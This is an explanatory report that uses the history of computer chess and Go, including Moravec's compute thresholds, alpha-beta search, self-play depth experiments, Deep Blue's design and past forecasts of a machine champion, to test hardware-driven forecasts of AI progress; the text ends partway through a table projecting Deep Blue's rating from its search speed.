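# Computer chess and Go as tests of hardware-driven forecasts of machine performance

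## What is a hardware-driven forecast?

Computer chess and computer Go are long-running branches of artificial intelligence research in which people write programs, and sometimes build whole machines, to play a board game as well as possible. In 1997 IBM's machine Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.

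A hardware-driven forecast predicts when machines will gain an ability from when enough computing power will be available for it. The forecaster estimates how much power the task needs, then extends the trend in computing power to find the year it will reach that level. The forecast also depends on an assumption that is easy to leave unstated, that somebody will have a program that can use the hardware when it arrives.

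*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) applied this reasoning to intelligence in general. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the threshold for overall human performance at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second, an old measure of computer speed). He traced how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900 and concluded that affordable machines this fast would appear in the 2020s. He explicitly stated the assumption about programs, which was that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines.

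The arithmetic fits on one line:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available now)

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) doubted that computing power sets the pace of progress. Moravec then worked through an example with round numbers. In it, a workstation runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, the task needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings, so the ability arrives in about year 20. A wrong guess about the threshold changes this date surprisingly little, because the wait depends on the threshold's logarithm. If the task needs ten times more power, the date slips by a little over three years. A mistake about the trend matters much more. If the doubling time is two years instead of one, the wait is forty years.

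### Three forecasts that look alike

Moravec's forecast rests on a hardware threshold. He derived his from the brain, but a threshold can come from almost anywhere, so a forecaster can use this method without any record of machines improving at the task. However, the forecast doesn't show how well a machine with half the required power would perform.

When a machine already plays, a forecaster can do better by measuring how its strength rises with speed. The Deep Blue team did this when planning its hardware, and expected to gain 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed. (Elo points are the units of chess ratings. A player with a 200-point lead scores about three points in every four games.) At that rate, a machine rated 400 points below the champion has to run a hundred times faster to catch up. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022)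 compares the team's figure with a similar one of its own, 242 points per tenfold increase, based on programs from 1957 to 2019. A forecast that uses such a curve is still hardware-driven, but it estimates the speed a machine needs from measured playing strength.

A performance-trend forecast leaves out computing power and extends the past ratings of programs. For example, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and extended the trend to 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an exception in a field whose forecasts have mostly been poor.

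That success does not by itself show that hardware-driven forecasting works, because past ratings may have risen through faster machines, better programs, or both. The two causes can be hard to separate. In 2008 the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped by about four years' worth of ordinary progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* attributes the jump to faster test computers and a stronger version of the program Rybka, which were introduced at the same time.

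### How such forecasts fail

The threshold may be wrong. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the modern chess program Stockfish reaches Kasparov's 1997 level on a 100 MHz personal computer from 1994. An ordinary desktop computer was therefore powerful enough three years before Deep Blue's match, but nobody had the program. The threshold depends on the program as well as the task, and it falls as programs improve. More recent forecasters try to allow for this. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, and cites evidence that the computing power an AI task requires halves roughly every year. If the price of computing also halves every year, Moravec's twenty years become ten.

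The trend may be wrong too. Moravec himself says that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A forecast depends heavily on which of these rates it extends.

A curve can flatten beyond the range in which it was measured. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played his chess machine Belle against itself at different search depths and found a steady gain of about 200 rating points for each extra half-move of lookahead. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* recounts that a follow-up with Joe Condon found diminishing returns beyond seven half-moves. Around 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues thought that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future, while the builders of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, projected a rating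 of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue's strength fell between the two predictions.

A hardware-driven forecast may also fail because the method is missing. This was the sharper part of Hanson's criticism. Moravec's examples of progress in step with hardware included chess, speech recognition and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought processor speed was the limit there, and had chosen problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew. If they were right, chess belongs to a biased sample of AI problems. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both enormous computing power and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and Hanson asked why knowledge gathering should be expected to keep pace with hardware. Moravec then conceded that if a few researchers received vast computing power overnight, "other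 bottlenecks would come to the fore". He still thought computer power was the pacing factor under the conditions of the time.

Finally, anyone who uses the price of computing to forecast when machines will gain an ability has to guess who will pay for the computing, and the guess can move the date by years. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but Moravec estimated that the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because laboratories that had started with the largest computers of the day ended up with cheap workstations. Chess was an exception because IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel all sponsored it at various times for the advertising a winning machine would bring. In Moravec's round-number model, dismissing all but ten of a thousand researchers and spending the savings on supercomputers brings the date forward from year 20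 to year 14, provided that ten people can make all the discoveries, which he doubted.

### Two kinds of bottleneck

A task has a hardware bottleneck if known programs could do it once computers became a thousand times faster. If the programs would still fail at that speed, the task has an algorithmic bottleneck, meaning that there is enough computing power but no known method of using it to do the task.

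Chess in about 1990 is a good test case. Deep Thought had a rating of 2552. The Deep Blue team's rule predicted a gain of 200 points for each tenfold speedup, so a thousandfold speedup would have added 600 points and put the machine above 3100, too strong for any human player. If the rule held that far, chess had a hardware bottleneck. Berliner's group in effect denied that it would hold.

When algorithms are the bottleneck, a hardware overhang can build up, in which computers are already powerful enough for a task but the programs are not good enough to do it. The 1994 personal computer is an example. After a long overhang, computers can gain the ability without new hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term only for a larger surplus, enough to run many powerful AI systems as soon as one exists.

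The word "overnight" matters in this test because faster hardware also speeds up the search for better algorithms. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, points out that researchers with faster computers can run more experiments in a given time. The faster computers might fail at a task at first, then succeed two years later with a method that nobody could have found on the old ones. It would then be hard to say whether hardware or algorithms had been the real bottleneck.

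### Why board games

Chess is a useful test mainly because it is "sharply defined" both in its allowed moves and in its goal, as the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The rules stay fixed for decades, so games from 1960 and 2010 test the same skill. Human champions set a widely recognised standard, and ratings place machines and people on one scale, although early machine ratings are rough. The records span decades but include few games between people and computers. Regan puts the number of notable games under standard tournament conditions, over forty years, in the low hundreds, with a dozen at most for any major version of a machine.

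The games' clear structure also limits what they can show. Neither game involves luck or hidden information, and a program can work out exactly what follows from any move without interacting with the world outside the computer. A robot in a kitchen can't predict the results of its actions this way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that no measure comparable to a chess rating exists for broad targets such as human-level machine intelligence.

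In chess, two players take turns moving six kinds of pieces on a board of 64 squares. A player captures an enemy piece by moving onto its square, and wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot stop. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move once placed, but a player removes enemy stones by surrounding them completely. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

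The possible moves in chess or Go form a game tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, until the game ends. In principle, one could work backward from the endings to find the result of perfect play. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10^120 lines of play, and that a machine checking a million of them per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

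Programmers measure the depth of the tree in plies. A ply is one player's turn, so what chess players call a move, White's turn and Black's reply, is two plies.

The branching factor is the average number of moves a program must consider in a position. Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016), in the paper that introduced AlphaGo, give about 35 legal moves per position for chess and 250 for Go, and game lengths of about 80 and 150 plies. Each additional ply multiplies the number of positions by the branching factor. At 35 moves per position, a chess computer a thousand times faster would search only about two plies deeper, unless its program could safely skip some moves.

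No program can reach the end of the tree, so it has to stop somewhere and score the positions it has reached. It does this with an evaluation function, a rule that assigns a position a number for how good it is for one side. Shannon's version counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program then works backward from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best replies, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

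### Elo ratings, Go ranks and handicaps

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns a difference between two ratings into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. For D = 200 the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over a hundred games that might mean 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, also gives 0.76 for a 200-point lead. It differs slightly from the formula at larger gaps (at 400 points the table gives 0.92 and the formula 0.91) because more than one curve can reasonably be used.

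Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the zero point is arbitrary. On FIDE's scale, 2200 is roughly master level, 2500 is the grandmaster threshold, and Kasparov was the first player to pass 2800. The scale may also have a ceiling, as Regan argues. If a program could draw one game in ten against any opponent, even a perfect one, its expected score would never fall below 0.05, and by the formula no opponent could be rated more than about 510 points above it. A curve from speed to strength could then flatten because little room was left for better play.

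Go players mostly measure strength by rank. Beginners start at 25 or 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve, then rises from 1 dan to 8 or 9 dan. Professionals have their own dan grades, far above the amateur ones. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, generally one for each rank of difference, according to *Dan and Kyu ranks* from the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association. A 3 kyu player is four ranks below a 2 dan, because 1 dan comes directly after 1 kyu, so they may start with four extra stones.

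Converting stones into Elo points is partly guesswork. In *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, Labelle (2016) collected estimates for one stone that range from about 50 to about 300 points. The Go server KGS uses 148 points for weaker players and 226 from 2 dan upward, so a player one rank stronger wins about 70% of even games among weaker players and nearly 79% among strong ones. On this scale, a program that improves by three stones gains more Elo points at 5 dan than at 10 kyu. Large handicaps are harder to convert because, according to KGS's *Rating System Math*, the relationship is probably not strictly linear beyond a few stones.

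## How does computer speed become chess strength?

A faster chess computer can examine more positions before it has to move, so it can look further ahead. Searching each extra ply requires multiplying the computer's speed by a roughly constant factor, and in the 1970s and 1980s programmers found that each extra ply raised a program's rating by a roughly constant amount. If both patterns hold, a forecaster can convert any speedup into Elo points.

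### Minimax and alpha-beta

The name for working backward from the scores, as in Shannon's example, is minimax. Suppose again that White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers good for White:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
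| A | +1, +4, +2 | +1 |
| B | −2, +5, 0 | −2 |
| C | +3, −1, +2 | −1 |

Each of White's moves is worth the lowest score in its row, so White plays A. In a deeper tree, the program passes back the lowest score when Black is to move and the highest when White is to move.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. The program tracks the score each side can already guarantee (alpha for one side, beta for the other) and abandons a move once it cannot beat that score. Here it scores all three replies to A and finds that White can get +1. It then turns to B, where the first reply scores −2. Black can hold White to −2 or worse there, so B cannot beat A and the program skips the other two replies. At C, the first reply scores +3, so C could still beat A, but the second scores −1 and rules it out. The program has scored six positions instead of nine.

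The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had looked at the −1 reply to C first, it would have needed to score only five positions. If it had taken B first, then C, then A, it would have scored all nine, because neither B nor C scores high enough to rule out the move after it. A good program therefore tries the most promising moves first. Alpha-beta still counts as brute-force search, which examines every line of play to a set depth except those that provably cannot matter.

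The saving becomes enormous in a deeper tree. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), by the chips' designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, explains why with the example of a move that leaves the queen undefended. To reject this move, a program needs to find only one good reply, or refutation, which is the capture of the queen. But it must check every answer to the capture, in case one of them wins the queen back. The part of the tree that rejects bad moves therefore alternates between levels where the program searches one move and levels where it searches all of them, so only about half of the levels multiply the number of positions to search.

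With 38 moves per position and a search of 12 plies, the numbers are:

full minimax: 38^12 ≈ 9 × 10^18 positions

perfectly ordered alpha-beta: 38^6 + 38^6 − 1 ≈ 6 × 10^9 positions

One of the two equal terms counts the lines in which White's moves must all be checked, and the other counts the lines in which Black's must. For the tree above, the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Hsu's own estimate for the pruned search, in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), is about 4 billion positions. At Deep Blue's usual speed of 200 million positions a second, the full search would take more than 1,400 years and the pruned one about half a minute.

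### From speed to rating points

In the perfectly pruned tree each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about the square root of 38, or 6.2. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, the article in which Deep Thought's builders, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), described their machine, uses a factor of six. If k is this factor, the number of positions grows as k^depth, and so:

extra plies = log(speedup) ÷ log(k)

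If each additional ply takes six times as much computation (k = 6), a thousandfold speedup adds 3.9 plies, compared with only about two for a search without pruning. Going from 12 plies to 13 takes the same sixfold speedup as going from 5 to 6.

The formula shows that depth grows with the logarithm of speed. It doesn't show that strength grows steadily with depth, which is something that only games can establish. If each ply does add the same number of rating points, then:

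rating gain = points per ply × log(speedup) ÷ log(k)

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Monty Newborn proposed that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds 100 rating points. With k at 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes about two and a half doublings, so Newborn's rule is equivalent to about 250 points per ply. He had compared how many positions different programs searched in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, with their tournament ratings. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from speed, since the programs on the fastest computers may also have been better written.

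If each doubling of speed adds the same number of rating points, chess ratings can rise in a straight line while computing power grows exponentially. At 100 points per doubling, a program whose speed doubles every two years gains 50 points a year. Forecasts depend heavily on the number of points per doubling. A machine 400 points below the champion needs to be 16 times faster if each doubling is worth 100 points, but 256 times faster if each is worth 50. If speed doubles every two years, closing the gap takes eight years in the first case and sixteen in the second.

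### Chess 4.x and Belle

Some of the first striking evidence came from Chess 4.x, a series of programs that David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote at Northwestern University. In Hsu's account in IEEE Spectrum, the two thought their program played at Class C level, between 1400 and 1600 on the US rating scale. After they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among Class A players, who are rated between 1800 and 2000. A Class A player beats a Class C player about nine times out of ten.

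The size of this jump is uncertain. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6* that Slate and Atkin estimated their program's strength at about 1800 in early 1976. For a program already that strong, success among Class A players would have been much less surprising. The program was also changing as it moved between machines. Marsland (1990) recounts in *A Short History of Computer Chess* that Chess 4.6, by then running on a fast Cyber 176, beat the Soviet program Kaissa in 1977. He takes the win as a sign that the American program had gone through far more development and testing. Chess 4.x passed 2000 in 1979, but we can't tell from its record alone how much of the rise came from faster computers.

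Ken Thompson's matches between copies of Belle isolated the effect of search depth, because the copies differed only in depth. Thompson and Joe Condon had started developing Belle, a special-purpose computer, in 1977. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle had circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions, and by 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second.

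Thompson's first experiment, published in 1982, used versions of Belle that searched from three to eight plies. Each version except the deepest played 20 games against the version one ply deeper, for a total of 100. The average gain was 246 points per ply, with no sign of a decline. The second experiment, published by Condon and Thompson in 1983, was a tournament among six versions that searched from four to nine plies. Every pair played 20 games, for a total of 300. The average gain was 217 points per ply, but the gains seemed to shrink a little from about six plies onward.

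Belle's results against other programs also supported the case for deeper search. It won the 1980 world computer championship after a playoff against the program Chaos. Marsland calls this win perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. Many AI researchers had found that idea hard to accept.

### Do the returns diminish?

For almost two decades nobody could say with confidence how much strength each extra ply added. Other teams repeated Thompson's experiment with their own programs and found average gains of between 195 and 232 rating points per ply. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reanalysed all of these experiments and concluded that none had enough games to measure the gains reliably. In one of Belle's matches, for example, the five-ply version scored 14½ out of 20 against the four-ply version,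 a gain of about 170 rating points. By Heinz's formula for the margin of error, the true gain could have been anywhere from about 20 to about 425 points. Noise this large could easily account for both the decline in gains in Belle's second experiment and the lack of a decline in the first.

Heinz estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and then ran such matches between versions of Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. Over 14,650 games, the version that searched seven plies was 169 points stronger than the version that searched six. The gain then fell with each extra ply, reaching 84 points for the step from eleven plies to twelve. Heinz found with 95% confidence that an extra ply was worth less at 9 to 12 plies than at 6 to 8, but the experiment was too small to determine the exact shape of the curve and covered only one program.

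The Houdini 3 figures, which Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, posted on a computer chess forum, show the same decline over a much wider range. Houdini was among the strongest programs of the early 2010s. In each match one copy could examine twice as many positions per move as the other. The matches had 5,000 games each at the lowest speeds and about 1,000 at the highest. A selection shows the pattern:

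| Positions per move | Gain in Elo points | Wins for the faster copy | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 179 | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| 1,024,000 against 512,000 | 115 | 40% | 51% | 8% |
| 4,096,000 against 2,048,000 | 79 | 31% | 61% | 9% |
| 8,192,000 against 4,096,000 | 78 | 29% | 64% | 7% |

Doubling the number of positions Houdini searched per move twelve times, from 2,000 to 8.2 million, added about 2,000 points. The first six doublings contributed more than two-thirds of this gain, so strength kept rising with speed, but later doublings added less. Laskos found that the gain from the next doubling is roughly 18,100 divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the number of positions per move. Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling fits this curve only near a million positions per move. It underestimates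 the gain at lower speeds and overestimates it at higher ones.

Draws account for much of the decline. The slower copy of Houdini won no more often at the top of the range than at the bottom, but it drew four times as often. Fritz 6 showed a similar pattern, as draws rose from 31% to 52% of games while the deeper version's losses stayed near 11%. One would expect this near a rating ceiling of the kind Regan describes. Draws aren't the whole explanation, though, because the faster copy of Houdini also won fewer games for each loss, about four at the top of the range compared with eleven at the bottom.

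The choice of opening can more than double the apparent gap between two programs. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 in games with a minute per side plus a little extra for each move. The newer version was 164 points stronger from openings that favour one side, but only 72 points stronger from more balanced openings, where more games end in draws. If the curve of strength against computer speed flattens at this level, that reflects the difficulty of losing a game of chess as much as the value of faster hardware.

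Chess programs keep changing their choice of move as they search deeper. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies, and Heinz reports that between 9 and 14 plies each extra ply still changed the chosen move about one time in six. This rate hardly fell with depth. Many of the later changes probably replace a good move with one that is only slightly better, which would explain why game results improve less and less as depth increases.

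Modern programs gain less from each doubling of speed. In *time odds matches*, a set of tests of engines against themselves, doubling Stockfish 14's thinking time from one second to two added 37 points, and doubling it from eight seconds to sixteen added 27. Blass (2026) wrote in a March forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that the best engines gain almost nothing from a doubling. The post gives no measurements, but one would expect this of programs that already draw nearly every balanced game.

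These figures don't show where Deep Blue would fall on Houdini's curve. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, far beyond the end of the table, but Houdini searched much deeper with the same number of positions. Depths in plies aren't directly comparable between programs either. Regan explains that modern programs search unpromising moves to a lower depth, which brings the branching factor below two. As a result, they can miss things within their stated depth. Stockfish 17 reaches a nominal depth of 12 plies from the opening position after searching about 11,000 positions, according to *Useful data*, while even perfect alpha-beta would need billions to reach that depth in a typical position.

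### Why self-play exaggerates the gains

Two copies of one program share an evaluation function and therefore its mistakes. If the program underrates attacks on its king, neither copy will play for such an attack, so the weakness doesn't lose games. The copies differ only in search depth, which therefore determines the winner of most decisive games. A different opponent can steer the game toward positions that the program misjudges, where searching another ply may not help.

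Human players repeatedly exploited the weaknesses of chess computers. In 1984 Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion, played a four-game match against David Levy, an International Master. Hsu describes the two as comparable in strength, but Levy exploited typical computer weaknesses and won all four games. Matches between different programs can also give a misleading measure of strength. Deep Blue's chess chips scored 95% in 40 games against commercial PC programs, which implies a lead of 300 to 500 rating points. Hsu dismissed this figure because the chips had won by repeatedly exploiting the same few positional weaknesses.

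Results against human opponents give a rough idea of how large the exaggeration was. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second, and its results at that speed gave it a rating a little above 2600. Deep Blue was about 270 times faster. If each extra ply required six times the speed and added 200 points, Deep Blue should have been more than 600 points stronger. Hsu puts its performance against Kasparov in 1997 at about 2875, a gain of roughly 275 points, or 35 per doubling of speed. This estimate is weak, because it rests on six games and the two ratings come from different scales. But Deep Blue also had a much better evaluation function than Deep Thought, so the gain from speed alone was probably even smaller.

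### Deep Blue as a machine

The 1997 version of Deep Blue was an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chess chips. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they had a theoretical peak of about a billion but sustained only 200 million, because the processors lost time communicating and could not share the work evenly. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the chips' work on one position. The sustained speed was therefore equivalent to about 8 trillion instructions a second.

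Hsu describes how Deep Blue divided a 12-ply search. One processor searched the first four plies in software, which increased the number of positions about a thousandfold. All 30 processors then searched these positions for four more plies in software, which increased the number another thousandfold. The chess chips searched the last four plies. The software covered two-thirds of the depth but handled less than 1% of the positions, so the team could give it complicated rules for choosing which positions to search more deeply without slowing the machine down.

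The chip generated moves with an eight-by-eight grid of circuits, one for each square. To find a capture, the circuits sent signals from each piece of the side to move along the lines it attacked, then picked out the most valuable enemy piece the signals reached. A second step found the least valuable piece that could take it, so the chip tried capturing a queen with a pawn before capturing a pawn with a queen. This method takes little computation to put strong moves first, an ordering that alpha-beta search relies on for its efficiency.

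#### Looking deeper where it matters

A search that stops everywhere at the same depth makes bad mistakes. For example, an eight-ply search might end just after the program has taken a knight in exchange for a pawn. If the opponent can take a knight back on the next ply, the program has won nothing, but it will still aim for this position. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Hsu and colleagues describe programs that, because of this effect, threw away pawns and pieces for no visible reason.

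The standard remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the set depth along captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is calm enough to score. It multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Searching four plies deeper would normally take up to a thousand times as many positions, so quiescence search improved play as much as a speedup of several hundredfold would have.

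ChipTest, an earlier machine by Deep Blue's designers, searched deeper wherever one side had only a single good reply. Hsu devised this method, called the singular extension, after noticing games in which two programs entered a long series of forced moves without searching far enough to find the outcome, so the winner was simply lucky. The extension once let ChipTest announce a checkmate 19 moves away. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue's software followed forcing lines to about 40 plies, while the rest of its search reached about 12.

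#### What Deep Blue knew about chess

The chip evaluated positions in two stages. A fast evaluation took one clock cycle and covered the largest and simplest terms, such as the value of each piece on its square and whether a pawn could outrun the enemy king. A slow evaluation took 11 cycles and scanned the board one column at a time for finer features, including pins, trapped pieces, weak pawns and control of open lines. If a king had not yet castled, the slow evaluation scored its safety on either side and in the centre, then combined the three scores according to how easy castling would be. The circuits for this stage filled almost half of the chip's core. Only about 15% of positions in deep searches needed the slow evaluation, so it reduced speed only slightly.

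Hsu thought this evaluation function was probably more complicated than any in the computer chess literature, but in IEEE Spectrum he compared its judgement of a single position to that of a middling amateur.

The team had put chess knowledge ahead of speed. In Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, in 1996, the score was level after four games, then Kasparov found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice." For the rematch, the designers fitted as much chess knowledge as they could onto a revised chip and made the weight of each feature adjustable in software, so they could correct problems between games. More programming could have made the system two to four times faster, but they spent the time on chess knowledge instead. By Newborn's rule, the extra speed would have added 100 to 200 points, so they must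 have expected knowledge to add more, or doubted that the rule still held at this level.

Most of Deep Blue's speed came from its custom chips and from running 480 of them at once. Its chess knowledge was in the evaluation function's features and their weights, which grandmasters helped choose. Alpha-beta, quiescence search and the extensions were algorithms that made better use of a given number of positions searched, and were separate from both the hardware and the knowledge of chess strategy.

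In practice the categories overlap. In early 1997 a hardware bug slowed a test chip to about the same number of positions per second as the fastest commercial program on a PC, and the chip still won all ten games against two of the top programs. Its advantage apparently came from its chess knowledge, but a PC would have needed billions of instructions a second to run the chip's evaluation at that rate. Much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge was practical to use only because Hsu had built it into hardware.

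## Did Deep Blue win on schedule?

Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov on 11 May 1997. By then people had been predicting a machine champion for almost forty years. The earliest predicted date was 1967, and some people thought it would never happen. A few based their forecasts on computing power, a few extrapolated from past ratings, and most relied on judgement.

### The forecasts

The most famous forecast was thirty years too early. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Simon had prepared the address with Allen Newell, and they published it in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints Simon's grounds: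 a program that proved theorems, another that played decent checkers, several that knew "the rudiments of chess", and the general pace of research. His grounds included no estimate of the computing power a champion would need, and he could not extend a trend in chess ratings because the first complete chess programs were only just appearing.

David Levy, the International Master who later beat Cray Blitz, was more cautious. In 1968 he bet that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. The bet was only about Levy, who was much weaker than the world champion. In 1984, a panel of experts at a computing conference still disagreed on whether a program would ever beat the world champion. Deep Thought beat Levy by four games to none in December 1989, and five months later Thompson wrote that the world champion's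 defeat was "in sight".

Levy (1986) made a performance-trend forecast in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* He extrapolated from the 1967–1985 ratings of chess programs and found that they would reach world champion level in 1994.

The same graph appears in a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn, which also contains a survey they conducted at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, Canada. They collected answers from 43 computer scientists and strong players on what year a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Jay Whitley summarised the results in Phelps and Whitley's *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (1993), a discussion on a Usenet chess group. Among those who named a year, the mean was 2005, and Whitley put the median at about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu answered 1994, Robert Hyatt 2000, and David Cahlander never. The median is probably the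 better summary, because the mean leaves out everyone who said never and a few very late dates can raise it a lot.

The date on Levy's graph was 1994, but he evidently didn't trust the line he had drawn, because his own prediction was 2014. Deep Blue won in 1997, three years after the graph's date and seventeen years before Levy's.

In the 1993 discussion, Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, moved his forecast from 2000 to between 2010 and 2020. He thought programs already searched deeply enough but lacked the knowledge to beat Kasparov or Karpov, which in this report's terms is an algorithmic bottleneck. His example was an isolated passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can defend. Such a pawn wins some games and loses others. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not, because the outcome lay further ahead than it could search.

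Hans Berliner erred in the other direction. Rocks's February 1989 newspaper column, *'Deep Thought' in chess*, reports that Berliner confidently predicted that Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. The column also wrongly describes Berliner as the head of the Deep Thought project. It gives no reasoning for his prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts about deeper search that his group expressed around 1990. He may have assumed that the new machine would have much more chess knowledge. A year later, Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a machine champion within four years, according to Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990).

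Two forecasts relied on hardware. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, made one in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990). In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he recalls estimating how many moves ahead a champion-level program must look, then using the speed of special-purpose chess computers to work out when one could look that far. He gives the result as 1998. Secondary accounts of the book disagree, some giving 1998 and others 2000, and his recollection after the event can't settle which is right.

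The other hardware-driven forecast came from the builders. In October 1990, Hsu and colleagues wrote that speed alone would let their next machine seriously challenge the world champion, and that with other planned improvements it would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Date for a machine champion | Compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Judgement | By 1967 | 30 years early |
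| Levy's bet | 1968 | Judgement | No win over Levy himself before 1978 | Not comparable |
| Levy | 1986 | Ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Berliner | 1989 | Judgement | By 1992 | 5 years early |
| 43 people at Edmonton | 1989 | Judgement | Mean 2005, median about 2000 | 8 or 3 years late |
| Adams | 1990 | Judgement | By 1994 | 3 years early |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Hardware | 1998 or 2000 | 1 or 3 years late |
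| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Hardware, plus planned improvements | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Hyatt | 1993 | Judgement | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years late |
| Russell and Norvig | 1995 | Ratings | 1997 | On time |

A five-year error matters more in a short forecast than in a long one. Hsu's team thought it might need only two years, and it took nearly seven. Levy's graph projected eight years for something that took eleven. Russell and Norvig were exactly right, but they were forecasting only two years ahead.

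In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament.

### From speed to a date

The builders' forecast is worth following step by step, because their later machines provide a check on it. In 1990 Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and played at a level of about 2600. The team planned to combine 1,000 new chips, each searching at least three million positions a second. They assumed that a thousand chips would be at least 300 times as fast as one, since the chips could not share the work perfectly. The whole machine would then search about a billion positions a second, roughly 1,333 times as many as Deep Thought. With six times as many positions for each extra ply, and 200 rating points per ply:

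log(1,333) ÷ log(6) ≈ 4 extra plies

4 × 200 = 800 points

This gave the planned machine a rating of 3400. Hsu and colleagues described that as 500 points above Kasparov's record, so on their scale Kasparov stood at about 2900 and Deep Thought was 300 points behind him.

Their figures amount to about 257 points for each tenfold increase in speed. The planning rule is lower, at 200 points. The next table applies both rates to the machines Hsu's team built, starting from Deep Thought's rating of 2600. The speeds come from Coding Horror's blog post *Chess*.

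| Year | Positions per second | Rating at 200 points per tenfold | Rating at 257 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 2 million | 2685 | 2710 |
| 1991 | 7 million | 2795 | 2850 |
| 1996 | 100 million | 3025 | 3145 |
| 1997 | 200 million | 3085 | 3225 |

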